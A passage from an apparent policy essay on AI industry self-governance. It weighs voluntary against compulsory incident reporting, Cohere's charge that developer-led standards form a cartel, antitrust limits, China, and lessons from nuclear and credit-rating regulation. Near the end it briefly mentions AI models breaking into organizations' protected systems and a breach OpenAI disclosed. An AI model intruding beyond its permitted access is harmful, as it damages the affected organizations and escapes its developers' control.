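Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but Zuckerberg opposed a new regulator. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be among the first companies the new authority assesses. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call when Canada joined it.

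In September, Meta's Zuckerberg implied that AI companies didn't need to slow down together to be careful, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay counts in Meta's favor. But a company that waits alone bears the whole cost, so it is likely to wait less often and for less time than if its rivals waited too. And if Meta doesn't wait when the others do, it can take their customers.

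Huang's case suggests that companies object more to a regulator than to sharing incident reports. His company, Nvidia, helped lead the drafting of SAFE. Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so a rule that slowed the developers down could reduce its sales, while a confidential exchange of incident reports would not.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has the opposite worry, that a few powerful companies will set rules for everyone else. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, calls the plan "a cartel by any other name." Gomez accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to dominant companies writing them, deciding how fast the technology moves, and asking for exceptions to competition law.

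Gomez compares the developers' plan to credit ratings. In 1975 the US securities regulator officially recognized three rating firms without publishing how another could qualify. There were still only three 25 years later. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison is a good warning about one of the planned authority's duties, deciding who qualifies to audit AI models. If the largest developers choose the auditors and pay them, the auditors may be lenient and new ones may struggle to qualify.

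The argument is less convincing against sharing incident reports. A report that helps Cohere avoid an accident doesn't raise Cohere's costs or slow it down, unless the large developers keep the reports to themselves. Cohere competes with these companies and would benefit if they had less influence, but it has also signed the Paris call, which includes early warnings and common technical standards. So the dispute is mainly about who controls the standards and the pace of development. The Frontier Model Forum worked with lawyers to keep its agreement within antitrust law, and limited what members could share and how they could use it. An agreement among developers to delay models would be much harder to defend without government backing.

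China poses a problem that US developers can't solve by agreeing among themselves. WANO kept both Russian and Ukrainian operators as members during a war, partly because a Russian reactor accident would hurt everyone's business. US developers currently see their Chinese competitors as companies that copy their models, and the Chinese and US governments both stayed out of the Paris call. Warning a Chinese developer about a faulty test would probably give away little, but promising to wait would give it time to catch up.

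### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The Frontier Model Forum wants the reporting of near misses to remain voluntary. It argues that the law should require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents, because a broad rule would give officials too many trivial reports. Shipping companies that set quotas for reports had much the same problem. The forum also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government.

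Critics doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough even for serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris call but that, without regulators to follow up, "it will never work."

US nuclear plants must report to the NRC and also share information confidentially through INPO. The compulsory reports make it harder for a plant to hide its worst problems from other members. The NRC is also lenient toward violations found through INPO, which addresses much of the forum's worry about sharing. AI developers have started with voluntary sharing, and in the United States only a few state laws back it up.

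OpenAI now supports compulsory federal reporting of serious incidents, and wants developers to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into. Lehane wrote that voluntary standards should add to such rules, not replace them. It is easier to support a law before Congress has written it, but OpenAI has already disclosed its own breach, so it has an interest in making its rivals disclose theirs.
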